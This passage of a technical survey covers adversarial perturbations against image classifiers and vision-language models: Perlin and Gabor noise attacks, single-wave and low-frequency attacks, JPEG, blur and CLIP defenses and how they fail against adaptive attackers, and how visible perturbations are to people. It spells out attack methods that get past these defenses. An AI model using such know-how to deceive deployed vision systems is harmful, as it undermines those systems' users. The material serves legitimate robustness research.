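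The methods also differ in how much preparation they need. Tiles and DCT waves need none, while the learned decoder and QEBA's principal components need gradients from other models. DPAttack uses about 15 queries per image to choose a block size for standard models, which matters when the limit is 50 queries but hardly at all when it is 10,000.

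## Why can computer-graphics noise fool many classifiers on many images?

Perlin noise and Gabor noise are patterns that graphics programs use to draw natural-looking textures. Adding one of these patterns faintly to photographs can change an ImageNet classifier's predictions on a third to more than half of the images. The best-supported explanation is that convolutional networks trained on photographs respond strongly to wave patterns like these, whatever the picture shows. The patterns' resemblance to particular textures accounts for some of the errors, and their large ℓ2 norm accounts for few.

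### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes a classifier's predictions on many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, look for a pattern v that satisfies

‖v‖ ≤ ε and P[class(x + v) ≠ class(x)] ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε is the size limit and 1 − δ is the desired fool ratio over random images x. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. Whenever x + v still gets the label of x, DeepFool finds the smallest extra step that changes it. The algorithm adds this step to v, brings v back within the limit and continues with the next image.

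With 10,000 training images and an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, the resulting patterns changed 78% to 94% of predictions on new images for six ImageNet networks. For GoogLeNet, 500 training images, fewer than one per class, were enough to change more than 30% of predictions. The pattern for VGG-19 also changed at least 53% of the predictions of each of the other five networks.

The patterns look striped or blotchy. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm five times, with the images in a different order each time. The resulting patterns looked similar, but the cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1. Waves would behave this way, since a wave and a copy shifted by a quarter of a cycle look alike but have a cosine similarity of zero.

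In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) search for a pattern v that disturbs a hidden layer as much as possible. Let J(x) be the matrix that turns a small change in image x into the resulting change in the layer's output. They maximize the sum of ‖J(x)v‖_q^q over a batch of images, with q = 10 and the ℓ∞ size of v fixed. With 64 images and a limit of 10/255, the resulting patterns had fool ratios of 60% for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50. Layers near the input tended to give the strongest patterns, some of which resemble the images that most activate edge-detecting units.

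Shift symmetry gives a reason to expect waves here. If we measure both the perturbation and the change in response with the ℓ2 norm, the best pattern v maximizes vᵀMv, where M is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the images. In a convolutional layer with wrap-around padding and no stride, shifting the picture shifts the response by the same amount. If shifted pictures are also as common as the originals, M is itself a convolution, and its leading eigenvector can be a single wave. The earlier result about waves as singular vectors covered only linear networks, but this argument also allows ReLUs because it averages over images. It is only approximate for real networks, which use strides, and for an ℓ∞ limit.

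### How to generate the noise

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, noticed that such patterns resemble graphics noise and tried the noise itself as an attack. Their Perlin noise follows these steps:

1. Lay a grid with cells of λx × λy pixels over the image and give each grid point a random direction, a vector of length one.
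2. At each pixel, take the four surrounding grid points. For each, compute the inner product of its direction with the offset from the grid point to the pixel.
3. Blend the four values with weights based on s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 across a cell.
4. Add up to three more layers of noise, halving the grid spacing each time.
5. Replace the total S at each pixel with sin(2πφS).

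The last step turns soft blotches into bands. The sine completes one cycle each time S rises by 1/φ, so the local frequency is φ times the slope of S. With φ = 10 and a slope of 0.005 per pixel, the bands repeat every 20 pixels, or about 11 times across a 224-pixel image. The pattern's four adjustable parameters are λx, λy, φ and the number of layers.

Gabor noise consists of many copies of one small wave packet at random positions. The packet is

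g(x, y) = e^(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos[(2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω)].

Here λ is the wavelength in pixels, ω is the direction of the wave and σ controls how quickly the packet fades. A wavelength of λ gives 224/λ cycles across a 224-pixel image. The random positions don't change which frequencies the packet contains, so the noise is close to a single wave if the packet is broad and covers a wider band of frequencies if it is narrow. A fourth parameter sets the number of directions, from one to twelve, with one direction producing stripes. Co and colleagues then even out the contrast so that the pattern swings between its extremes everywhere.

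### How often random patterns work

Co and colleagues drew 1,000 random patterns of each kind and added them to 5,000 ImageNet validation images with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. Their measure counts every wrong label, including the mistakes a model already makes on unaltered images, so it is higher than the fool ratio would suggest. The last column below corrects for this by assuming that every image the model already got wrong stays wrong. All the numbers are for one Perlin pattern:

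| Model | Error, unaltered | Error with the pattern | Correct predictions lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 69% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 65% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 47% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 32% |

Computer-graphics noise is one of the strongest patterns for fooling classifiers. On Inception-v3, the median error was 57.7% for Perlin noise and 49.1% for Gabor noise, compared with 27.0% for random noise that changed every pixel value by the full 16/255.

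The model's adversarial training used gradient-based perturbations, including ones made for other networks. It helped against individual Perlin patterns, but an attacker who can try all 1,000 patterns on each image still causes errors on 79.4% of images.

In *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) used a tighter perturbation limit of 12/255. The median Gabor pattern changed 34.9% of predictions for Inception-v3, 46.8% for ResNet-50 and 55.5% for VGG-19. Random noise changed 13.2%, 25.8% and 21.0%, respectively.

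### Tuning the parameters

Perlin noise has only four parameters, so an attacker can search for good values. Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next values to try. They tuned a universal pattern for Inception-v3 on 50 images, using only the predicted labels. The pattern produced an error rate of 71.4% on the 5,000 test images, slightly above the 98th percentile for random patterns (70.2%).

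The search converged within 100 trials, or 5,000 queries on 50 images. But the best of 100 random patterns has an 87% chance of being in the top 2%, so tuning adds little here.

Tuning saves more when the attacker has the model's scores and chooses a pattern for each image separately. The table compares this attack on Inception-v3 with Bandits-TD, the tiled attack by Ilyas and colleagues, under the same limit of 16/255:

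| Attack | Query cap | Success rate | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, tuned | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 |
| Perlin, tuned | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 |
| Perlin, random | 1,000 | 91.6% | 36.3 |
| Bandits-TD | 100 | 36.7% | 29.0 |
| Bandits-TD | 1,000 | 73.6% | 224 |
| Bandits-TD | 10,000 | 96.9% | 888 |

Co and colleagues describe the saving as a factor of 100, based on 8.4 queries versus 888, but these figures were measured under different query caps. With a cap of 1,000 for both attacks, the factor is 27. If we count each failure as 1,000 queries, it falls to about 5.

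Four parameters also can't describe every useful perturbation. Raising the query cap from 100 to 1,000 adds only 1.2 percentage points to the tuned attack's success rate, while Bandits-TD, when allowed 10,000 queries, succeeds more often than the tuned attack.

### The simplest pattern, a single wave

Tsuzuku and Sato go further by using a single wave. Their "single Fourier attack" requires choosing only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical frequency, and needs only predicted labels. For ImageNet, they averaged the heat maps of four networks, picked the frequency with the highest fool ratio and used the same wave on every image and network. They also tried taking the wave's sign, which turns smooth stripes into hard-edged ones.

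| Perturbation | ℓ∞ limit | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10/255 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Single wave | 10/255 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Sign of the wave | 10/255 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Precomputed universal perturbation | 10/255 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| Random noise | 20/255 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
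| Single wave | 20/255 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |
| Sign of the wave | 20/255 | 74.1% | 66.9% | 79.0% | 62.5% |

The precomputed perturbations are the best of those that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made for other trained networks. They changed at least 78% of predictions on the networks they were made for, so a single wave trails a tailored universal perturbation by more than the table shows.

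### Does ℓ2 size explain it?

Under an ℓ∞ limit, a pattern that changes every pixel value by the full amount has the largest possible ℓ2 norm. Graphics noise comes close to this maximum, so its size alone might make it more damaging than weaker patterns. But if size were the main cause, any pattern with the same ℓ2 norm would work about as well.

The Gabor experiments contradict this. The random noise in these experiments changes every value by exactly the limit, so no Gabor pattern can be larger, yet the median Gabor pattern fooled the networks about two to three times as often as the random noise did.

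The single-wave results also show that ℓ2 size doesn't explain why some patterns work much better than others. Noise spread uniformly between −20/255 and 20/255 has about 1.6 times the ℓ2 size of a wave with amplitude 10/255, yet the wave changed more than twice as many predictions on all four networks. Taking the wave's sign raises its ℓ2 size by about 40%, but at 20/255 it slightly lowered the fool ratio for ResNet-50 and DenseNet. Size does matter when the pattern stays the same, since raising the amplitude from 10/255 to 20/255 increased the fool ratio.

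### Does the noise imitate textures?

A second explanation is that ImageNet networks recognize objects largely by texture, and the noise looks like the texture of some class. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the first claim. If texture matching were the main cause, classifiers should assign most of the altered images to a few classes with textures like the noise.

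Some noise patterns push many images toward the same wrong label, but most do not. On Inception-v3, "window screen" accounted for 37.8% of the errors under the strongest Gabor pattern. Under another Gabor pattern that was almost as strong, the most common label, "quilt", accounted for only 6.0%. For about 90% of Gabor patterns, the most common wrong label applied to at most 9% of images. Perlin noise pushed images more strongly toward particular labels, such as "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain", but about 80% of its patterns sent no more than 10% of images to any one label.

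The texture explanation also predicts that networks trained to use shape should resist universal perturbations. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019), using four ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet, Stylized-ImageNet or both. When they optimized a universal perturbation for each model with an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, every model misclassified 88% to 93% of images, so learning from shape doesn't remove the weakness.

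The training data partly determine which patterns a network is sensitive to. The perturbation for the ordinary model raised the error of the model trained only on Stylized-ImageNet from 39.8% to just 48.3%. The perturbation for the Stylized-ImageNet model raised the ordinary model's error from 23.9% to 56.5%. The experiment used optimized perturbations, so it tests the texture explanation for Perlin and Gabor noise only indirectly.

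### Do the networks share a sensitivity to certain waves?

If convolutional networks share a sensitivity to certain waves, a single wave should fool them, and the same wave should work across architectures. Both predictions hold on ImageNet. Waves of one frequency fooled all four networks that Tsuzuku and Sato tested, and in the larger study by Co and colleagues, the error rates that the patterns caused on different models had correlations of at least 0.80. The multilayer perceptrons mentioned earlier, which have no convolutional layers, were mostly insensitive to single waves.

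Co and colleagues also tested YOLO v3, a convolutional network that both locates and names objects. Three-quarters of the Perlin patterns cut its average precision by half or more. Co and colleagues take this as evidence against the texture explanation because the task is partly spatial, but a detector can also use texture to recognize the objects it locates.

It is less clear which frequencies matter most. Among Gabor patterns, longer wavelengths were associated with more errors. Among Perlin patterns, a higher φ, which makes the bands finer, was associated with more errors on the four models without adversarial training. A peak in sensitivity at middle frequencies could produce both trends if most of the Gabor patterns had frequencies above the peak and most of the Perlin patterns had frequencies below it. Testing this would require plotting error against each pattern's measured spectrum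 instead of its parameters.

These experiments also don't fully separate the effects of architecture and data, because the ImageNet classifiers learned from the same or closely related photographs. Testing the same patterns on transformers trained on ImageNet would help. Wani and colleagues (2026) found that random noise changed about half of a vision-language model's answers, whichever frequencies the noise contained. This gives no sign that the model is more sensitive to one frequency band, but random noise lacks the regular stripes of the patterns used in these experiments.

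### Later noises and where the patterns fail

*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of graphics noise. Simplex noise is a variant of Perlin noise that uses a grid of triangles instead of squares. Worley noise shades each pixel by its distance to the nearest of a set of random points, producing a pattern of cells. With an ℓ∞ limit of about 12/255, Worley noise with 100 points caused error rates of 62% to 63% on Inception-v3, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and 42% on a network designed by automatic search.

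The results for Simplex noise are less reliable. Its four-dimensional version caused a 51% error rate on Inception-v3 in one test and 27% in another with the same stated limit. The two tests used different software, which may explain the gap.

The patterns have little effect in several situations:

- **Some images.** For a quarter of the images, at most 0.3% of Gabor patterns changed Inception-v3's prediction. VGG-19 was far less stable, and for a quarter of its images at least 90% of the patterns worked.
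- **Some datasets.** A single wave hardly affected three of the four MNIST networks, as described earlier.
- **Targeted attacks.** Most patterns spread their errors over many classes, so an attacker can't easily force a chosen label.
- **Strongly defended CIFAR-10 models.** Under Simplex and Worley noise, a standard ResNet-56 had accuracies of 48% to 56%. A model adversarially trained with PGD scored 85% to 86%, close to its 87% under Gaussian noise.

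Other defenses help less. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training VGG-F on images with universal perturbations, but a new perturbation still changed 76.2% of its predictions, down from 93.7%. Co and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities of three of their ResNet-50 models, which raised accuracy under the worst universal perturbation from about 8% to 20.4%. However, they had made those perturbations for single models, and an attacker could make one for the combination.

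## Do denoising and adversarial training stop low-frequency perturbations?

Denoising does little against low-frequency perturbations because it mainly removes fine detail and leaves smooth changes in place. Adversarial training can reduce their effect, but only up to the perturbation size used in training. Within that limit, a low-frequency attack may find failures faster, but it can't do more damage than the worst perturbation without a frequency restriction. Several recent defenses for CLIP and vision-language models also depend on removing fine detail, and their best results come from tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the defense.

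### What denoising removes

A denoising defense alters each image before the classifier sees it, to try to remove any perturbation. Blurring is the simplest example. In an image 224 pixels wide, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel keeps 93% of the strength of a wave that repeats 14 times across the image, but only 8% for a wave that repeats 80 times.

JPEG compression splits an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, takes the DCT of each block and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step. With the usual brightness settings at quality 75, the step for the highest frequency is 50. In a block with little fine detail, a pattern at that frequency with a typical strength of up to 3 gray levels (out of 255) rounds to zero. The block's average brightness loses much less, because JPEG rounds it to the nearest whole gray level. The block averages of a 224-pixel image form a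 28 × 28 grid, which can represent waves of up to 14 cycles across the image. Guo and colleagues found that random noise did the most damage to an ImageNet model when its cutoff was about this frequency, so JPEG preserves much of what a low-frequency attack changes.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value separately. With 3 bits per color channel, only eight values remain, about 36 gray levels apart. Changing the input by 8 gray levels then alters about one rounded value in five. Rounding doesn't act specifically on high frequencies, so the argument about fine detail applies less well here than to JPEG.

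### The boundary attack against JPEG and 3-bit color

Guo and colleagues defended an ImageNet ResNet-50 by transforming its input images with either JPEG compression at quality 75 or reduction to 3 bits. They ran the boundary attack on 1,000 images that the model still classified correctly after the transformation. The attacker saw the defended model's predicted labels but didn't know which transformation it used.

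The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either defense. Within 30,000 queries, the low-frequency version reduced the average mean squared error to about 0.001, a typical change of about 8 gray levels per pixel value. Without a defense, the low-frequency version needed fewer than 3,000 queries to match what the ordinary attack achieved in 30,000.

The low-frequency attack still needed more queries with the defenses in place. On the undefended model, as reported earlier, the median image needed about 1,100 queries to reach the same error. Medians and averages aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

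Step size, as well as frequency, may explain why the ordinary attack failed. The ordinary attack adjusts the size of its noise steps, while the low-frequency version uses large, fixed steps. If the ordinary attack takes smaller steps after failed ones, both defenses could round the smaller steps away completely. Testing a low-frequency attack with adjustable steps, or an ordinary attack with large, fixed steps, would separate the effects of step size and frequency.

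### Frequency masks against competition defenses

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker asked whether low-frequency attacks work because they search fewer dimensions or because they use low frequencies in particular. They used the Momentum Iterative Method, which follows a running average of the gradient and was the top attack in a 2017 NeurIPS competition. They restricted its perturbations with one of four masks, which kept low, middle, high or randomly chosen DCT frequencies.

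All four masks kept n² of the frequencies in a 299 × 299 image, for each size n from 32 to 256. At n = 128, this is about 18% of the frequencies, and the low mask extends to about 64 cycles. Untargeted attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and ran for one or ten steps, while targeted attacks had a limit of 32/255 and ran for ten steps.

The undefended model was NASNet, a convolutional network. The main defended model was an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, which all four of the top competition entries included. Each entry also processed the image first, and Sharma and colleagues tested these four preprocessors in front of the adversarially trained model:

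- a denoising network, trained so that the classifier gives similar outputs for clean and denoised images (the winning entry)
- random resizing and padding
- shearing, shifting, zooming and rotation
- median smoothing, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighborhood

The low mask beat the other three masks in every setting. Smoothing the perturbation, or shrinking and enlarging it, gave results like those of the low mask. Dimension reduction alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. Whether the low mask also beat the unrestricted attack depended on the target:

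| Attack and target | Low mask compared with no mask |
|---|---|
| White-box, adversarially trained model | Better with one step and in targeted attacks; about the same with ten untargeted steps |
| White-box, undefended model | Worse |
| Made for the adversarially trained model, tested behind the preprocessors | Much better |
| Transfer to defended models | Better when untargeted; targeted attacks did not transfer |
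| Transfer between undefended models | No better |

Low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often with the winning denoiser as without it, even in targeted attacks, where the attacker needs the model to output one particular label out of a thousand. In the transfer tests, the defended models were roughly as vulnerable to these perturbations as the undefended one.

On CIFAR-10, restricting perturbations to low frequencies weakened transfer attacks as well as the white-box attacks described earlier. Perturbations made for one adversarially trained model caused errors on a second one 38.1% of the time when they used all frequencies, but only 25.4% when they used the lowest 8 along each axis. Perturbations made for a standard model caused errors 14.4% of the time in both cases, barely above the target's 12.9% error rate on unperturbed images.

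### Why the restriction helps against robust models

Krishnamachari and colleagues connect these attack results to their gradient measurements. Adversarially trained ImageNet models are most sensitive to low frequencies, and if most of the gradient's energy is there, a low-frequency mask discards little of it. Standard ImageNet models have more of their sensitivity at middle and high frequencies, so the same mask removes components the attacker could have used.

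This explains why the restriction weakens the attack only slightly, but not why it can help a white-box attacker. If the loss were linear, the best single step under an ℓ∞ limit would follow the signs of the full gradient, and no mask could improve on it. The mask can therefore help a one-step attack only if the loss is nonlinear over a step as large as 16/255. The high-frequency part of the gradient may change direction too quickly to be reliable over that distance. An attacker who takes ten steps recomputes the gradient each time and so needs the mask less, which fits the results in the table.

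The preprocessors have a more direct effect, because smoothing or resizing removes fine detail from the perturbation. An attacker who ignores them loses that part of the perturbation. The low mask instead confines the perturbation to low frequencies, which survive preprocessing.

For undefended models, these results are compatible with the query savings in earlier sections, because a white-box attacker already has the gradient and doesn't need to search for it.

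### What a low-frequency attack cannot show

Suppose a developer limits perturbations to size ε. The low-frequency perturbations within that limit are a subset of all the perturbations within it, so for any image x,

max L(x + δ) over low-frequency δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε  ≤  max L(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If a model classifies half of its test images correctly under every perturbation within a given limit, no low-frequency attack within that limit can reduce its test accuracy below 50%.

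In practice, developers rarely know the true maximum. They run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly, which gives only an upper bound on robustness. Suppose an unrestricted attack fools a model on 40 of 100 images, and a low-frequency attack fools it on 50, of which 35 are the same images. Together they fool it on 55, so its worst-case accuracy is at most 45%, not the 60% measured with the first attack alone. The low-frequency attack fools the model on 15 more images because the unrestricted attack failed to find perturbations that it was also allowed to use.

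In the competition results, unrestricted white-box attacks with ten steps consistently succeeded against the adversarially trained model, so it had little worst-case robustness at 16/255 for a low-frequency attack to overcome. The low-frequency attack's strong results against models with preprocessors came from comparing it with an unrestricted attack, and neither attack accounted for the preprocessors. The comparison shows that testing with unrestricted perturbations overstated the protection the preprocessors gave.

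The inequality applies only if both sides use the same norm. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained their ImageNet models with an ℓ2 limit of 3. A single wave with an amplitude of 4/255 in all three color channels of a 224×224 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 4.3, so it exceeds that limit even though its ℓ∞ norm is small.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against perturbations larger than the training limit, and can even make a model worse on them. An ℓ2 limit of 3 allows a typical change of about 2 gray levels per pixel, far less than visible fog causes. The fog exceeded the limit, so the sharp drop in accuracy on foggy images described earlier doesn't contradict the model's robustness to small perturbations.

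### Training against low-frequency perturbations

Sharma and colleagues left open whether low-frequency weaknesses are hard to remove or whether adversarial training had included too few examples of them. Experiments by Maiya and colleagues support the second possibility, at least for small perturbation limits. They confined PGD to one frequency at a time, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ordinary adversarial training improved robustness across the whole spectrum, including low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, it reversed the profile, making low-frequency attacks the most effective.

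The ImageNet result differs from the result on the competition model, but the test conditions also differed. The competition model's training included perturbations made for other networks, and the attack on it was four times as large.

Maiya and colleagues also trained 64 models per dataset, each on adversarial perturbations at a single frequency. Each model resisted attacks at the frequency it was trained on, even when that frequency was low. Training on middle or high frequencies protected against a wider range of frequencies than training on low ones.

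They present the low-frequency result as a disagreement with Yin and colleagues. But the fog-noise training described earlier also made a model more robust to single low-frequency waves, even though it failed against fog. Both experiments suggest that a model can learn to withstand the low-frequency changes it trains on without learning to handle every other change at the same frequencies.

In another test, they split each adversarial step into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part:

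δ = λ · α · sign(g_low) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(g_high),

where α is the step size and λ sets the weight of the low part. On ImageNet, a larger λ made the model more robust and less accurate on unaltered images, until robustness dropped steeply at λ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then also fell steeply. Training against low frequencies alone therefore leaves gaps elsewhere.

The same researchers criticize the reasoning behind blur and JPEG defenses. They argue that restoring correct predictions with a low-pass filter doesn't show that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency, because the opposite test isn't available. Removing low frequencies also removes much of what identifies the object. They add that much of the early evidence came from CIFAR-10, where standard models are sensitive to fine detail.

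### Spectral rectification for CLIP

Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR), the defense that Nie and colleagues built for CLIP, uses a low-pass filter as a reference point. For each picture, it does the following:

1. Blur the picture with a Gaussian low-pass filter of radius 40 in the frequency grid, and compute CLIP's internal representation of both versions.
2. If the cosine similarity between the two is at least 0.85, treat the picture as unattacked and leave it alone.
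3. Otherwise, take three small gradient steps that change the picture by at most 4/255 per pixel value. The steps move its representation toward that of the blurred version and away from that of the original.
4. Classify the best version found along the way.

Across 16 datasets, CLIP's average accuracy under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 rose from about 1% to 58.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 63.6% to 62.9%. Under a stronger attack with a limit of 4/255, accuracy on six general object datasets was 66.4%, compared with 30.8% for plain low-pass filtering.

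In some of these tests, the defended model did better on attacked images than on ordinary ones. On a dataset of aircraft types, it scored 31.2% under the PGD attack and 22.7% without it. Nie and colleagues suggest that the perturbation contains information about the decision boundary. An attacker who uses the true label pushes the image directly away from the correct class, so a defense that pushes it back is using information about that class. An attacker who knew about the defense would have no reason to supply that information.

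Nie and colleagues tried attacks with several goals, but report none designed to account for CSR. They state that CSR depends on perturbations being mostly middle- and high-frequency. The color-remapping attack described earlier breaks this assumption, and CSR raised accuracy under that attack by only 1.5 percentage points, to 3.7%.

A low-frequency perturbation should also be able to pass the check in step 2. If the radius is the filter's standard deviation, the filter keeps 94% of a 14-cycle wave, so the perturbation would shift both representations similarly and their similarity would stay high. The perturbation would have to be larger, though, because low-frequency attacks on CLIP need a much looser size limit than high-frequency ones. CSR may therefore work well under very small limits but poorly under looser ones.

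Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, tested CSR on three vision-language models with a strong white-box attack at 4/255. The attacker again ignored the defense. TextVQA asks about writing in pictures, and VQAv2 asks more general questions. The last column is for a defense that simply compresses the image's frequencies:

| Model and benchmark | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, with CSR | Attacked, with frequency compression |
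|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, TextVQA | 48.6% | 10.9% | 24.2% | 29.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VQAv2 | 76.4% | 30.3% | 58.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TextVQA | 71.1% | 4.4% | 4.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, VQAv2 | 80.4% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 69.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, TextVQA | 76.5% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 47.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, VQAv2 | 75.8% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 63.0% |

CSR helped LLaVA, which uses a CLIP image encoder, but had almost no effect on the other two models. Frequency compression removed much of the damage in those two, so the perturbations still depended on fine detail. CSR more likely had little effect because its threshold and filter suit CLIP's representations and would need new settings for other models. However, frequency compression lowered Qwen's accuracy on unattacked TextVQA pictures from 71.1% to 54.9%.

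### Attackers who know the defense

An attacker who knows about a defense can account for it when computing perturbations and look for ones that survive it. Attackers commonly handle a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding, by substituting an approximate gradient, and handle a random defense by averaging the loss over many random draws.

Many evaluations don't include an attacker who knows about the defense. *FPT-Noise* (2025) adds frequency-adaptive noise to counter attacks on CLIP, and its main tests assume that the attacker has the model's weights and gradients but is unaware of the defense. The paper reports a gain of 52 percentage points in accuracy under a PGD attack at 1/255, but this result applies only to attackers who are unaware of the defense.

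Chen and colleagues' defense, SmoothShift, smooths the image and then randomly shifts, rotates or rescales it. Against an attacker unaware of the defense, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, it raised LLaVA's TextVQA accuracy from 10.9% to 42.4%. Smoothing alone reached 29.2% and the random transformation alone reached 40.4%, so most of the benefit didn't come from removing fine detail.

The movement works by changing how the perturbation lines up with the square patches the model divides its input into. A shift of three pixels helped a lot, while a shift of 14 pixels, exactly one patch, helped much less. Movement, too, should work less well against smooth perturbations, because within a patch, a three-pixel shift completely reverses a wave that repeats every 6 pixels but hardly changes one that repeats every 84.

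SmoothShift protected the model less when the attacker included the defense in the attack and averaged over its random settings. More averaging generally lowered accuracy further, but accuracy stayed above that of the undefended model.

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes DiffCAP, which uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations and adapts the amount of denoising to each picture. The paper reports that DiffCAP remained robust against an attacker who used both techniques. It attributes this partly to the uncertainty about how much denoising each picture gets, and reports that such attacks take prohibitively long. The time required makes an attack less practical, but it doesn't rule out a successful perturbation within the perturbation limit.

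*Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) also tests its denoising method against an attacker who adapts to it, and finds the method more robust than JPEG compression and two other methods. JPEG compression is a weak baseline, since a label-only attacker got past it without knowing it was in use.

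## Are low-frequency perturbations easier or harder for people to see?

Whether smooth or fine perturbations are easier to see depends on the viewing distance and the image. People are best at detecting waves of a few cycles per degree of visual angle, and viewing distance determines which waves in a picture fall in that range. Fine noise is harder to see on texture than on a plain sky. People can barely detect perturbations of the smallest magnitudes, but in a small test at much larger magnitudes, they noticed smooth and fine ones equally often. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms measure only magnitude, so they ignore frequency, image content and viewing distance.

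### The contrast sensitivity function

The contrast of a wave is its amplitude divided by the average brightness. If the light from a screen varies between 99 and 101 units, the contrast is 1%. To measure human sensitivity, experimenters find the lowest contrast at which people can detect a wave on a plain background. Sensitivity is one divided by this threshold, and the contrast sensitivity function shows how sensitivity varies with frequency. Vision scientists measure frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle, because the eye responds to how large a pattern appears. A thumb held at arm's length covers about two degrees.

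Human contrast sensitivity, plotted against spatial frequency, forms an upside-down U. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human…* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at 2 to 4 cycles per degree, and *Noise Provides New Insights on Contrast Sensitivity Function* puts it at 2 to 6. Sensitivity falls at high frequencies mainly because the eye's optics blur fine patterns. It falls at low frequencies because cells in the retina respond to differences between neighboring areas, which reduces the effect of gradual changes in lighting. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines 18 datasets into one model, in which sensitivity also depends on brightness, color, and the pattern's size and position in the visual field.

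In *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss in OPA1-Related Autosomal Dominant Optic Atrophy*, the contrast sensitivity of 15 people with normal vision peaked at an average of 2.2 cycles per degree, where they could detect a contrast of about 0.65%. On a typical screen, light output rises roughly as the 2.2 power of the pixel value, so a wave with an amplitude of one gray level around mid-gray has a contrast of about 1.7%. Tsuzuku and Sato used single waves with amplitudes of 10 or 20 gray levels against ImageNet networks. At 10 levels, the contrast is about 17%, or 26 times the threshold, so such a wave would be obvious on a plain gray background if its frequency were near the peak.

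### From cycles per image to cycles per degree

Cycles per degree equals cycles per image divided by the angle the image spans in degrees. Doubling the viewing distance roughly halves that angle, so it roughly doubles every frequency in cycles per degree. The last column uses Cai and colleagues' scale of 60 pixels per degree, at which a 224-pixel image spans only 3.7 degrees.

| Cycles per image | Image spans 10° | Twice the distance (5°) | 60 pixels per degree (3.7°) |
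|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 56 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 15 |
| 112 | 11.2 | 22.4 | 30 |

When the viewer steps back so that the image spans 5 degrees of visual angle instead of 10, the 14-cycle wave moves into the most visible range, while the 112-cycle wave moves further away from it. Stepping back can therefore make a smooth perturbation easier to see and fine noise harder, without changing the pixels the classifier receives. The image also covers a smaller area of the visual field, which lowers the viewer's sensitivity and offsets some of the gain for the smooth wave.

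Enlarging a small image has an even larger effect. At 60 pixels per degree, a CIFAR-10 image spans about half a degree, and its highest-frequency horizontal wave has 30 cycles per degree. Enlarging the image to span 10 degrees reduces this to 1.6 cycles per degree. "High-frequency" perturbations on CIFAR-10 can therefore look coarse to a person viewing an enlarged figure.

### Why equal norms do not mean equal visibility

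The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person can detect. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, estimate it for every wave in an 8 × 8 pixel block, using a model developed for image compression. They assume a viewing distance of 60 cm, at which a 224-pixel image spans 6.8 degrees. The table converts their thresholds for horizontal and vertical waves into gray levels and removes a safety factor of two that they apply in their attack:

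| Cycles per image | 14 | 28 | 42 | 56 | 70 | 84 | 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles per degree | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 14.4 |
| Smallest visible amplitude | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The threshold for the finest diagonal pattern is 8.6 gray levels, about 12 times the lowest in the table. Neither norm reflects this difference, because a wave's amplitude largely determines its size in both norms, whatever its frequency.

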